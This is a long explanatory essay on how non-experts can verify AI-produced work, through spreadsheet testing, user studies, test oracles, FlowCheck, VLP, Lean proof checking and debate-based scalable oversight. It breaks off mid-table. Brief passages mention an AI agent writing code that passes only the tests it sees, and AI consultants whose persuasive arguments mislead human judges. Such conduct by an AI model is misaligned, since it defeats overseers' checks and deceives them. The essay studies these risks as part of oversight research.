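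Margaret Burnett's research group at Oregon State University built checking into spreadsheets. *End-User Software Engineering* (Burnett, Cook and Rothermel, 2004) describes a teacher with a spreadsheet of grades. When she sees a correct grade, she ticks it, and the borders of the cells used to calculate it turn from red towards blue as more of their connections are tested. When she sees a wrong grade, she marks it with a cross, and the tool shades the cells most likely to contain the fault.

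She can also state a rule, which programmers call an assertion, such as that every course average must lie between 0 and 100. The tool then calculates the possible range from the formula. If that range is 0 to 105, the tool circles the two conflicting ranges in red. In this example, they conflict because the exam weights don't add up to 100%. The teacher can catch the error without knowing how to debug a formula, as long as she knows which grades are possible.

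Burnett, Cook, Pendse and colleagues (2003), in *End-User Software Engineering with Assertions in the Spreadsheet Paradigm*, tested assertions with 59 end users. Users who had assertions corrected more faults and worked more efficiently. But the researchers had supplied the assertions, and ordinary users have little reason to seek out such a feature. Wilson, Burnett and colleagues (2003), in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, therefore had the tool make deliberately bad guesses. It might suggest that an employee's hours on Monday range from −1 to 0. The guess is meant to surprise users into finding out what assertions are and correcting it. The approach encouraged users to enter assertions that helped them find errors.

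These tools still depend on the user to recognise a right answer. Ko and colleagues report that between 5% and 23% of end users' judgements about spreadsheet values were wrong, and that people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. They conclude that a tool should give more weight to a user's rejection than to a user's approval. Even a few wrong judgements can make faults much harder to find, because the tool uses them to decide where the user should look. Ruthruff and Burnett (2005), in *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging*, mention one study in which only 4.3% of judgements were wrong, but these affected 60% of participants' success in finding faults. In another, nearly a quarter were wrong, and they affected 74% of debugging efforts.

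### Ten professionals and eight AI analyses

Virk and Liu recruited marketing and sales staff, who had less information than someone inspecting a spreadsheet because they saw no formulas or code. The first of two surveys included ten people who used marketing data at work at least monthly but had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of the television company's sales, written by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that is now old, and listed any shortcomings.

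Virk and Liu made the task easier than everyday checking in several ways. They edited the explanations where necessary so that each described the code faithfully in plain language. Every task had a highlighted warning beside it that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. But the company was fictional, which made checking harder because participants could not compare the results with sales they remembered.

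Every analysis had at least one flaw. The table lists some of the flaws and the kinds of knowledge that Virk and Liu thought could reveal each one.

| Task | Flaw | Knowledge that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 | Technical or general |
| Find the settings that maximise sales | Treated a competitor's online advertising as adjustable | Marketing |
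| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Gave an error figure that is hard to interpret | Technical or general |
| Add variables that help predict sales | Left out the delayed effect of marketing | Technical or marketing |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Left out holidays | Marketing |
| Estimate the effect of more promotions | Left out diminishing returns | Technical or marketing |

Participants didn't consistently find any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. They could handle some technical material, though, since 72% of the flaws they identified involved technical content. A chief marketing officer complained that the forecast came with no data or illustration and that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The complaint was fair, given an average squared error of 134 million. A marketing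 associate who read the same explanation saw no obvious deficiencies and thought comparing two models was productive.

Some criticisms were mistaken. The test set was too small, as one participant sensed, but this person wanted to use more of the data for testing than for training, which would leave the model with too little to learn from. The survey can't show how often such readers would reject good work, because it included no sound analyses. It also doesn't give an overall catch rate comparable to the 60% from spreadsheets, because the list of flaws included any valid ones that participants raised.

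### The limit nobody questioned

One of the flaws that everybody missed could be spotted without statistics. The AI had to find the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales "within reasonable ranges". It took this to mean the ranges in the historical data. Suppose the company had spent between $20,000 and $50,000 a week on advertising. The program would try amounts within those limits and might report that $50,000 is best.

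Anyone who has managed a budget could ask what would happen at $60,000. An answer at the edge of the permitted range suggests that the limit determined it and that sales might have kept rising with more spending. The explanation included the limit, and Virk and Liu regard spending more than before as an intuitive strategy, yet none of the ten participants asked about a higher budget.

A statistician might defend the limit, because the data contain no week with higher spending. Removing the limit would not have helped, because a random forest is especially poor at predicting beyond its data. It averages outcomes it has already seen, so it would predict the same sales at $60,000 as at $50,000. But a careful analyst would tell the manager that the best spending level may lie outside the range and suggest a few weeks at $55,000 to find out. Without that advice, the manager could easily conclude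 that spending more than $50,000 is not worthwhile.

### Clearer steps and lists of alternatives

Virk and Liu thought such misses might happen because readers overlooked decisions buried in a paragraph, or because they noticed a decision but couldn't imagine a different one. In a second survey, 18 people read new analyses with each step under its own heading. For half of the tasks, they also saw two alternatives to each step.

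Clear steps made a substantial difference for only one flaw, an analysis that was supposed to cover prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed it when the steps were separate, compared with five of ten in the first survey. That is promising for such an easy change, but with so few people the difference could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.14), and the two surveys used different AI responses.

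When readers also saw alternatives, only four of nine noticed the same flaw. The extra text may have distracted them, since the alternatives were technical and the flaw was simple. People also found more flaws without the alternatives on two other tasks. On four tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, and most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may encourage people to think harder in general, though they consider this early evidence.

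Even alternatives that pointed directly at a problem often had little effect. For example, readers saw the average squared error beside a suggestion to use the average absolute error, with a note that it gives a better sense of the typical miss. This could help only readers who recognised that they couldn't interpret the first figure and that this mattered. Neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained why some people recognised better alternatives and others didn't.

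Nearly all the alternatives were about statistical method, which these readers knew least about. The survey doesn't show whether marketing staff would have made better use of a different kind of suggestion, such as "Compare the holiday weeks separately."

### Errors on the page and things left out

Participants noticed faulty statements more often than missing ones. When the AI proposed new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one that it should have added, such as the previous week's advertising. An advertisement may well bring in customers a week later, which is a familiar idea in marketing.

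A reader can judge a statement on its own by asking whether it is true or sensible, but can notice an omission only by knowing at least roughly what a good analysis would contain, which is much closer to being able to do the analysis. A better explanation doesn't necessarily help. The explanations in this study were faithful to the code, and a faithful explanation of a program that ignores holidays need not mention them.

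Most participants also failed to notice that the explanation of sales peaks left out holidays, although they surely knew that people buy more televisions at some times of year than at others. Virk and Liu think participants struggled to apply familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. A text about correlations and variables leads readers to think in those terms rather than about holidays such as Christmas. People in a paid online survey may also have had little interest in the details, and some comments suggested impatience with explanations of method.

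A follow-up experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking half the readers to list shortcomings and asking the other half, "Does this analysis allow for holidays?" If the second group nearly always answered correctly, readers had the knowledge but the open question hadn't prompted them to use it. This study's evidence on omissions is fairly limited, since Virk and Liu describe the pattern without giving separate rates for the two kinds of flaw. But it agrees with the spreadsheet experiments, where people could see every formula and still overlooked what had been left out.

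If the pattern is real, a non-expert should probably list what the explanation ought to cover before reading it. The marketing manager could spend five minutes noting what moves television sales, such as holidays, competitors' prices, big sporting events and last week's advertising, and then look for each item in the text. This uses only knowledge the manager already has, and it makes gaps in the analysis easier to notice. It would not reveal a technical omission, such as the failure to test the model on later weeks.

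### How often people check at all

Outside a study, nobody reminds people to look for mistakes before every answer. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States, conducted in May 2025. An open question about whether, why and how they check what AI gives them received 890 usable answers. About 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

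These are self-reports, and "sometimes" could mean one answer in fifty. The survey is also well over a year old, and habits may have changed as AI has improved. Several respondents described checking less as they came to trust the system. Panko's ships' officers give reason to expect this, because skipping a check saves time immediately and usually causes no visible harm.

People gave sensible reasons for both habits. Those who check mentioned work for clients, responsibility for the result, fear of looking stupid and having been given invented references before. Many of those who don't check used AI only for entertainment or felt that checking defeats the purpose of using it. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step", one respondent said. Others trusted the answers because the AI "has access to the entire internet", which is a poor reason to trust them even when they are right.

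In the full sample, 70% said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so ignorance of the risk doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, as with the vibe coders. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI can be wrong but responded well to advice to verify the results, and some wanted to know how. One asked how often AI is wrong. Panko gave students that kind of figure about their own task, and it may be more useful than the general warning that Virk and Liu's participants saw eight times.

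Some people check only when something looks wrong. In the survey, 11% said they check when an answer seems suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. The true share is probably higher, because respondents described their habits in their own words and may not have listed every reason. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who rely on suspicion won't check an answer if all its errors are hard to detect.

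Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and 4 of those look odd. A user who checks only odd-looking answers can catch at most 40% of the errors, however thorough the check. If a newer model avoids 3 of the 4 odd-looking errors, 7 errors remain and only 1 looks odd. The user now gets fewer wrong answers but can catch at most 14% of them.

A quarter of the respondents said they compare AI answers with other sources, mostly search engines and websites. This works well for a date, a quotation or the side effects of a drug, because someone else has published the answer. It is little help with an analysis of a company's own data. The marketing manager can't look up next month's sales. To check the forecast, the manager would need either a test that a bad forecast could fail or help from a person or another AI system that can judge the method.

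## Turning a result into something a layperson can test

The marketing manager can't judge whether a random forest suits 27 weeks of sales data, but does know what the company sold last month. The manager could delete the last five weeks from the file, have the system forecast them from the other 22, and compare the forecasts with the real figures. This would show how far off the system was for those five weeks, without the manager having to judge the analysis itself.

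The manager also needs a simple forecast to compare with the model's, such as assuming that all five weeks will match the last week left in the file. If the model were no better than this and each week were a coin toss, it would still beat the simple forecast in all five weeks one time in 32. The real risk of a fluke is higher, because neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other. A test on five weeks in spring also wouldn't show how well the model forecasts December.

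The manager's own sales record is what software testers call an "oracle", a source of right answers. Non-experts can check work they couldn't have produced if they find a question they know the answer to and leave the rest to a machine. They can run a program on cases they understand, have fixed rules translate it into readable text, or have a computer check a proof that the program meets a stated requirement.

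### Examples and a discount rule

Suppose a shop owner wants to give 10% off orders of $100 or more, and an AI system writes a program that mistakenly gives the discount only on orders above $100. The only error in the code is a ">" that should be a "≥", and the owner can't read code.

The owner can still write down some orders and what each customer should pay, then run the program on them. Writing the amounts first is best, because people easily accept a plausible figure on the screen.

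| Order | Customer should pay | Program charges |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $150.00 | $135.00 | $135.00 |
| $99.99 | $99.99 | $99.99 |
| $100.00 | $90.00 | **$100.00** |
| $100.01 | $90.01 | $90.01 |

Most people would try something like $50 and $150, and both work. Only an order of exactly $100 exposes the error. An owner who tried 50 different random amounts between one cent and $200 would have a 1 in 400 chance of including $100.00. Customers would find the error sooner, since shops tend to use round prices.

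Professional testers deal with this by trying values just below, at and just above every number in a rule. A layperson can learn to do this quickly, but it doesn't help find limits the owner doesn't know about. If the program also withheld the discount from orders above $1,000, nothing in the owner's rule would suggest testing an order that large.

Past orders can also serve as test cases if the shop applied the same rule by hand and knows what it charged. But if the program gets 30 randomly chosen orders right, that shows only, with about 95% confidence, that it gets fewer than 10% of orders wrong.

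In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers, novices and professionals all tended to agree that they check AI-written code by running it, with a median of 4 out of 5 in each group. But clicking around until a program seems to work is a much weaker test than comparing its output with answers written in advance.

An AI system can help think of test cases, but it shouldn't also decide the right answers. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowCheck* that tools which generate tests from existing code tend to record what the code does, not what it should do. For the faulty discount program, such a tool might write a test that expects a $100 order to cost $100, and the program would pass. It would be more useful to ask the owner what a customer should pay for an order of exactly $100. The owner should also hide a few cases from the agent, which could otherwise write code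 that handles only the tests it sees.

### Pointing at what should change

Many faults in web apps involve a missing connection between what a user does and what the app should then change or save. In one of Vir and colleagues' examples, a shopping app displays "Discount applied!" when a customer enters a valid code but never changes the total. The researchers had three AI coding systems each build four apps in stages and found 23 distinct failures, such as an image gallery where clicking a thumbnail opened a different picture. Eleven of the 23 were problems with the connection between a user's action and its intended effect.

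FlowCheck lets people specify such links by clicking on the app itself. The shop owner selects the "Apply" button, then the total that should change and the box that the change should depend on. The tool turns this into a rule:

P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

*A* is the user's action, *w* marks what the app must update, and *r* marks where the new value must come from. In the current version, *P* can only be 1, for "always", or 0, for "never", though it looks like a probability.

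The tool then analyses the code without running it. It finds the function that responds to the button and checks whether any path through it leaves the total unchanged. The broken shopping app has such a path, so the rule fails. The same code and rule always give the same result, whereas a language model asked to look for bugs can give different results each time.

Vir and colleagues tested FlowCheck on four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 rules for each app and guided an agent to introduce 30 faults that broke some of those rules. FlowCheck found all 30, with no false alarms. They also asked three language models to find bugs in the same code, and the best of these, Claude Opus 4.7, found 26. The models often missed faults that occur only under certain conditions, such as a booking page that updates the cost for up to four guests but not for five.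 Sometimes a model found a fault but dismissed it as intentional.

The comparison favours FlowCheck because it had the exact rules, while the models had at most a list of features and a general checklist. Every fault broke a rule that the researchers had already written, so the perfect score shows that the checker works, but not that a shop owner would think of the right rules. Vir and colleagues plan a study with users but haven't run one. The tool also can't fully check apps built with React or Vue, because these popular frameworks create much of the page while the app is running.

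FlowCheck would pass the faulty discount program because it checks where a value comes from, not how the program calculates it, and the total correctly comes from the order. The owner could limit the rule to orders of $100 or more, but FlowCheck would then check only that the discount depends on a condition involving the order's value, so a program that tests for "above $100" would still pass.

Examples and FlowCheck complement each other because an example checks the exact amount in one case, while FlowCheck checks every route through the code for a missing connection. A shop owner who tested the booking page with two guests would see the right price and might never test it with five.

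### Translating code by fixed rules

The owner could spot the boundary error by reading the condition if it were in plain English instead of code. Asking the AI to explain the program may not reveal the error, because a language model may describe the program it was supposed to write: "Orders of $100 or more get 10% off." That summary would be wrong about the boundary, which the owner needs to check.

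Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, use fixed rules for most of the translation instead. Their system, VLP, breaks a Python program into its grammatical parts, much as a schoolbook diagram breaks up a sentence, and replaces each kind of part with a set English pattern. It keeps simple formulas as they are. The faulty line would come out roughly like this:

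If order_total > 100, total = order_total * 0.9

To find the error, the owner only needs to know that ">" excludes 100 itself.

A rule-based translation is more trustworthy than a model's summary because the rules use only the code, not the owner's request. The translation therefore can't describe what the owner wanted instead of what the program does. The rules also translate every ">" the same way. A programmer can check them once for everyone who uses them, but each new model summary may contain a new mistake.

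VLP still uses a language model for some of the wording. Programs often call ready-made functions with obscure names, and a literal translation would mean nothing to most readers. The model writes a short phrase describing what such a function does, while the fixed rules supply its inputs and show where the result goes. Readers should treat those phrases with the same caution as any other model summary. Yuan and colleagues didn't separately test how faithful the translations were.

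A long program's translation takes a long time to read, and readers can miss faults even in an accurate description, as the marketing professionals did. VLP therefore uses a language model to compare the original request with the translated lines and generate questions about possible mismatches. The shop owner might see the question, "Should an order of exactly $100 get the discount?" The owner can accept a suggested correction, keep the line or explain what they want. The system then changes the code and translates it again.

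### How well the translation works

Yuan and colleagues collected 394 bugs from programs written by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to see which ones such a text could reveal. Two programmers judged 325 of them recognisable in the translation, usually from a single line and its neighbours. About 45% of the recognisable bugs came from details the request had left open. However, the programmers were experienced and could see the failed tests and error messages. A layperson who doesn't know there is a bug would surely find fewer.

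In the main experiment, VLP raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But language models played the users and could consult a correct program before answering, so the result shows how much VLP can help someone who knows exactly what the program should do.

Eight real people, four of them with little programming experience, also tried VLP and three other methods. They rated VLP highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident in it. Only one experienced and one inexperienced user tried each method on each task, so the trial is weak evidence of how well non-programmers do with VLP.

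The questions can also become a burden. With GPT-5.4, VLP asked roughly nine questions per general programming task but 86 per finance task. Only 55% of the finance questions led to a change in the code, and the rest were false alarms. Someone who has to answer that many questions may start to click through them without thinking.

Some of the finance tasks required knowing about "look-ahead bias", which means letting a model use information from after the date it is meant to predict. The marketing manager's randomly picked test weeks have the same problem, and the manager wouldn't learn of it even from a faithful translation.

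It isn't clear how many people need such a translation. Yuan and colleagues cite an estimate that 63% of vibe coders are non-programmers, but one of their two sources, Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report*, doesn't contain it. The same figure appears in Hermann and Messick's *What you need to know about vibe coding*, where it refers to people "exploring" such tools. That article gives no method for the figure, and its publisher, Vercel, sells a vibe-coding tool. Many vibe coders probably can't program, but the 63% figure isn't well supported.

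### Four faults in one discount program

The boundary error is only one of the things that could go wrong with the owner's discount. The table compares how the three approaches would handle it and three other faults. (FlowCheck works on JavaScript and VLP on Python, so the owner couldn't currently use both on the same program.)

| Fault | Examples | FlowCheck | Rule-based translation |
|---|---|---|---|
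| A $100 order gets no discount | Found if the owner tries $100 | Missed | Visible in the condition |
| The app announces a discount but doesn't change the total | Found by almost any discounted order | Found if the owner sets the rule | Found if the reader notices that a line is missing |
| A $100.35 order costs $90.31 instead of $90.32 | Found if the owner tries an amount like this | Missed | Hidden behind "round to two decimal places" |
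| Shipping counts towards the $100, which the owner never considered | Found if an example includes shipping | Missed | Found if the reader asks what "order_total" includes |

The rounding fault comes from how computers store numbers. Ninety per cent of $100.35 is $90.315, which most shops would round up. A typical program stores the result as a number slightly below 90.315, so it rounds down. An owner who read "round to two decimal places" would approve it, and so would many programmers. But the owner can find the fault by running the program on that order, without understanding the cause.

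The translation is better at revealing behaviour that nobody thought to test. For example, a rule that withheld the discount above $1,000 would have its own line in the text, and the owner would probably wonder why it was there.

Shipping is the hardest case because the program can't be called wrong until the owner decides on a rule. An interview before the work starts might have raised the question. Otherwise, it would come up only if an example included a shipping charge or a reader was unusually curious.

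### A proof that anyone can check

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those that no example tests, and a computer can check it. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks every step. The person running the kernel doesn't need to understand the proof.

The most dramatic example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The conjecture is that all of the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line, where the real part is ½ (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude.

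The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At five minutes a page, reading that many pages would take about ten working years.

It took other people one day to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it after confirming four things (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics):

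- the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis
- the code compiles without errors
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
- several independent checkers accept the proof

Anyone with enough computing power can compile the code and run the checkers, using scripts that Rubinstein (2026) published in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. In Rubinstein's own run, all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the code passed a check by a second, independently written kernel.

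Understanding the formal statement is another matter. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is roughly:

If ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

A layperson can't tell whether those exceptions are harmless. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always left out. The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it has none. If someone had added another exception that removed all the hard cases, the kernel would still have accepted a proof of the weakened statement. A reader also has to know that Mathlib's ζ really is the zeta function.

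Laypeople can trust this statement because experts settled its wording before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, and specialists in the Lean and number theory communities vetted it. After Alpöge released the proof, these communities put the statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that the 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. Laypeople still need experts, but only to judge one short statement and the definitions it depends on.

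Proofs in ordinary prose have no such shortcut. At about the same time, Torres reports, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, but someone has to understand each one to judge whether it is real.

### What a proof about software guarantees

A computer can also check a proof about ordinary software, but the proof guarantees only the properties it states. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it doesn't show that the program gives the right answers. The faulty discount program could be proven memory-safe and still overcharge for every $100 order.

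To prove that a shop's checkout program charges the right amount, someone would have to state the discount rule formally. Mathematicians have long agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved, but nobody has vetted a formal statement of one shop's discount rule.

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, suggest a way for users to approve such statements. Their system, Astrogator, restates the user's request in a precise language that resembles English. The user confirms that the restatement matches what they meant, and a program then checks AI-written code against it. In a test on 21 tasks in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

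The remaining problem is that a specification can be accurate but incomplete. Let *U* be the set of programs the user would accept and *S* the set of programs that meet the specification. If the user describes the task correctly but leaves something out, *S* contains everything in *U* and some unwanted programs. The checker can establish that a program is in *S*, but the user needs it to be in *U*. For example, someone who asks for a new file at a certain location may forget to say who should own it. A program that makes the wrong person the owner would still pass the check.

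Such gaps can be hard to see even in a very short specification. Yuan and colleagues mention sorting as a task where users could approve a program's properties instead of reading its steps. The output has to be in order and contain the same items as the input. Many people would accept a specification that required only the correct order, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet it.

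### Choosing tests and reading specifications

Each of these methods lets people read the work with less expertise but requires more expertise to choose the tests or judge the specification. That is a good trade when the important cases come from the person's own field. For example, Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used Python but notices when a script mishandles an unusual month-end case. A programmer without accounting experience might well have missed it.

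Reading a specification also takes more care than everyday reading. The shop owner might approve the requirement that "a bigger order never costs less than a smaller one", which sounds like common sense. But a correct discount program breaks it, because a customer pays $99.99 for a $99.99 order and $90 for a $100 order. A checker would report a violation, and the owner would have to work out that the program is right and the requirement is wrong. (The owner might also decide that the discount is badly designed.)

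Turning a result into something testable helps a layperson less when choosing the test takes technical knowledge. The marketing manager can easily compare five forecasts with five sales figures, but has to know to hold back the latest weeks instead of random ones, and to remove them before giving the system the file. This knowledge is easier to share than the ability to judge a forecasting method, because a statistician could write the instructions once and any manager with weekly sales figures could follow them.

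## Using AI help to check AI

The marketing manager who can't judge a forecast could ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in it. The second system might explain that the program should have tested itself on the latest weeks instead of random ones. But it might also object to something harmless, and the manager is no better at judging the criticism than the forecast.

Researchers in scalable oversight think a weak judge may be able to supervise a strong model with the right help, even if that help comes from models the judge can't fully trust. If true explanations are usually easier to defend than false ones, a judge who hears the arguments should be right more often than one who works alone.

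### Conversation, critique and debate

The simplest help is conversation, where a person questions a model about its answer, for example by asking for its reasons or rephrasing the question. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer and the person decides which are real. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

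AI critiques can find flaws without making the person a better judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the model scores 50%.

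### One debate, step by step

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Suppose the claim is that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The debate goes like this:

1. The judge says whether the claim is true or false and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
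2. One copy of GPT-4o argues that the claim is true and another argues that it is false. Both have relevant sources and cite them.
3. The judge reads the arguments and can put a question to either debater, such as how a cited study measured what passed through the cloth.
4. The debaters reply and attack each other's case, and the judge can ask more questions. There are three rounds in all.
5. The judge gives a final verdict, a new confidence and a written reason.

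A debater on the wrong side might cite a study that found cloth masks worked well but tested only large droplets. A consultant could leave out that limitation, but an opposing debater has a strong reason to point it out. The judge doesn't need to know anything about masks beforehand, but must understand why droplet size matters.

The 68 judges completed 448 sessions of each kind. Half of them held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. The last two rows of the table combine results that Rahman and colleagues give separately for consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer and those who disagreed.

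| | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

Judges tended to move toward whichever side the consultant argued. They agreed with the consultant's side half the time before the conversation and 73% of the time afterwards. Debate's advantage was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and 5 points (which could be chance) among sceptics.

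This kind of consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, because real assistants aren't wrong half the time. If the consultant had been right in 90% of sessions and judges had reacted to it the same way, the judges would have scored about 79%, more than the 70% from debate. A judge who accepted every answer would have scored 90%. The trial is good evidence that hearing an opposing side limits the damage a misleading adviser can do, but it doesn't show that debate is better than deferring to a model that is usually right.

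### Judges who lack a text and judges who lack knowledge

Early trials of debate gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judges couldn't see, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2024 and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that more capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

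Hiding the text from the judge gives an honest debater specific evidence to point to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges in the 2023 trial went wrong under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can bring that evidence back into view. Hidden text is a reasonable model of supervising an agent that has read more files than any person could. It is a poorer model of lacking expertise, because a marketing manager may not understand the crucial sentence about a statistical method even after seeing it, whereas a judge will understand the crucial sentence in a story. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate without hidden text, using weaker AI models as judges, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

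Carro and colleagues tested 507 judges who lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to a text. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For one question, judges had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Anyone who believes such aircraft never existed will probably choose the second answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

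People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and a group that starts low partly through bad luck will tend to improve anyway. The groups' final scores also differ by only about nine points. The published percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultant group, and with groups that small, a gap of this size could easily be chance (p is about 0.25).

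Debate looks more helpful when more of the data is included. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, one with other people and one with AI models. Across all three groups, about 324 people improved from 48% to 59% accuracy after reading. That is still a modest score on questions with two possible answers. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

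### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In the first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, the people who outscored an unreliable assistant by chatting with it said they had cross-examined it and asked it for specific facts. This suggested that ordinary people can question a model well enough to find its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested a less favourable explanation. Participants may simply have answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On these questions, which test factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, the number of messages made no difference.

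This evidence is indirect. People probably talk longer about hard questions, so long conversations would go with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. But the simple strategy could produce much of the improvement without anyone finding a mistake in the model's reasoning. Let *k* be the share of questions that people think they know, *h* how often they are right about those, and *m* the model's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same on every question. Then

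accuracy together = *k* × *h* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

gain over the model alone = *k* × (*h* − *m*)

Suppose people think they know 30% of the answers and are right about 95% of those.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy together | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 74.0% | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 84.5% | 4.5 points |
| 95% | 95.0% | None |
| 99% | 97.8% | −1.2 points |

The strategy works well with a weak model but starts to do harm once the model is more reliable than people's own confident answers. In practice, the gain would probably disappear sooner, because models tend to do best on questions that people can also answer. The strategy also never catches mistakes about things the person doesn't know, which are the mistakes a non-expert overseer is supposed to catch.

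### Two studies with a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues wanted to see what people do when they can't rely on their own knowledge, so they chose questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The model's direct answer was right on three of the four. Participants knew it was right more often than wrong, and they had read advice on how to cross-examine it.

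Participants scored 55% alone, barely better than guessing. After the conversation, they scored 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, a catch rate of 37.5%. That rate is generous, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the person had slipped, guessed, already known the answer or looked it up against the rules. In the other 40 cases, about a fifth of the errors, people made the model contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. The overall score implies that participants also went wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. Checking therefore added about 9 percentage points to their score through corrected errors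 but took away about 13 through new ones.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but a statistical test didn't show an overall benefit. Those who had read both arguments did move less towards the model's answer, and were more accurate when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits the COVID-19 trial, where debate helped mostly by protecting people from a mistaken adviser.

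The second study may be a fairer test than the first, which gave people only seven minutes per question and no internet access. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same kinds of topics over several weeks. The freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 (now old), and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one example, they had to decide which of two Lojban sentences meant that someone at a funeral could only cry. GPT-4's suggestions included looking up "klaku", which it had translated as "cry", and "krixa", which it had translated as "scream".

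| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting every answer from the model | 75% |
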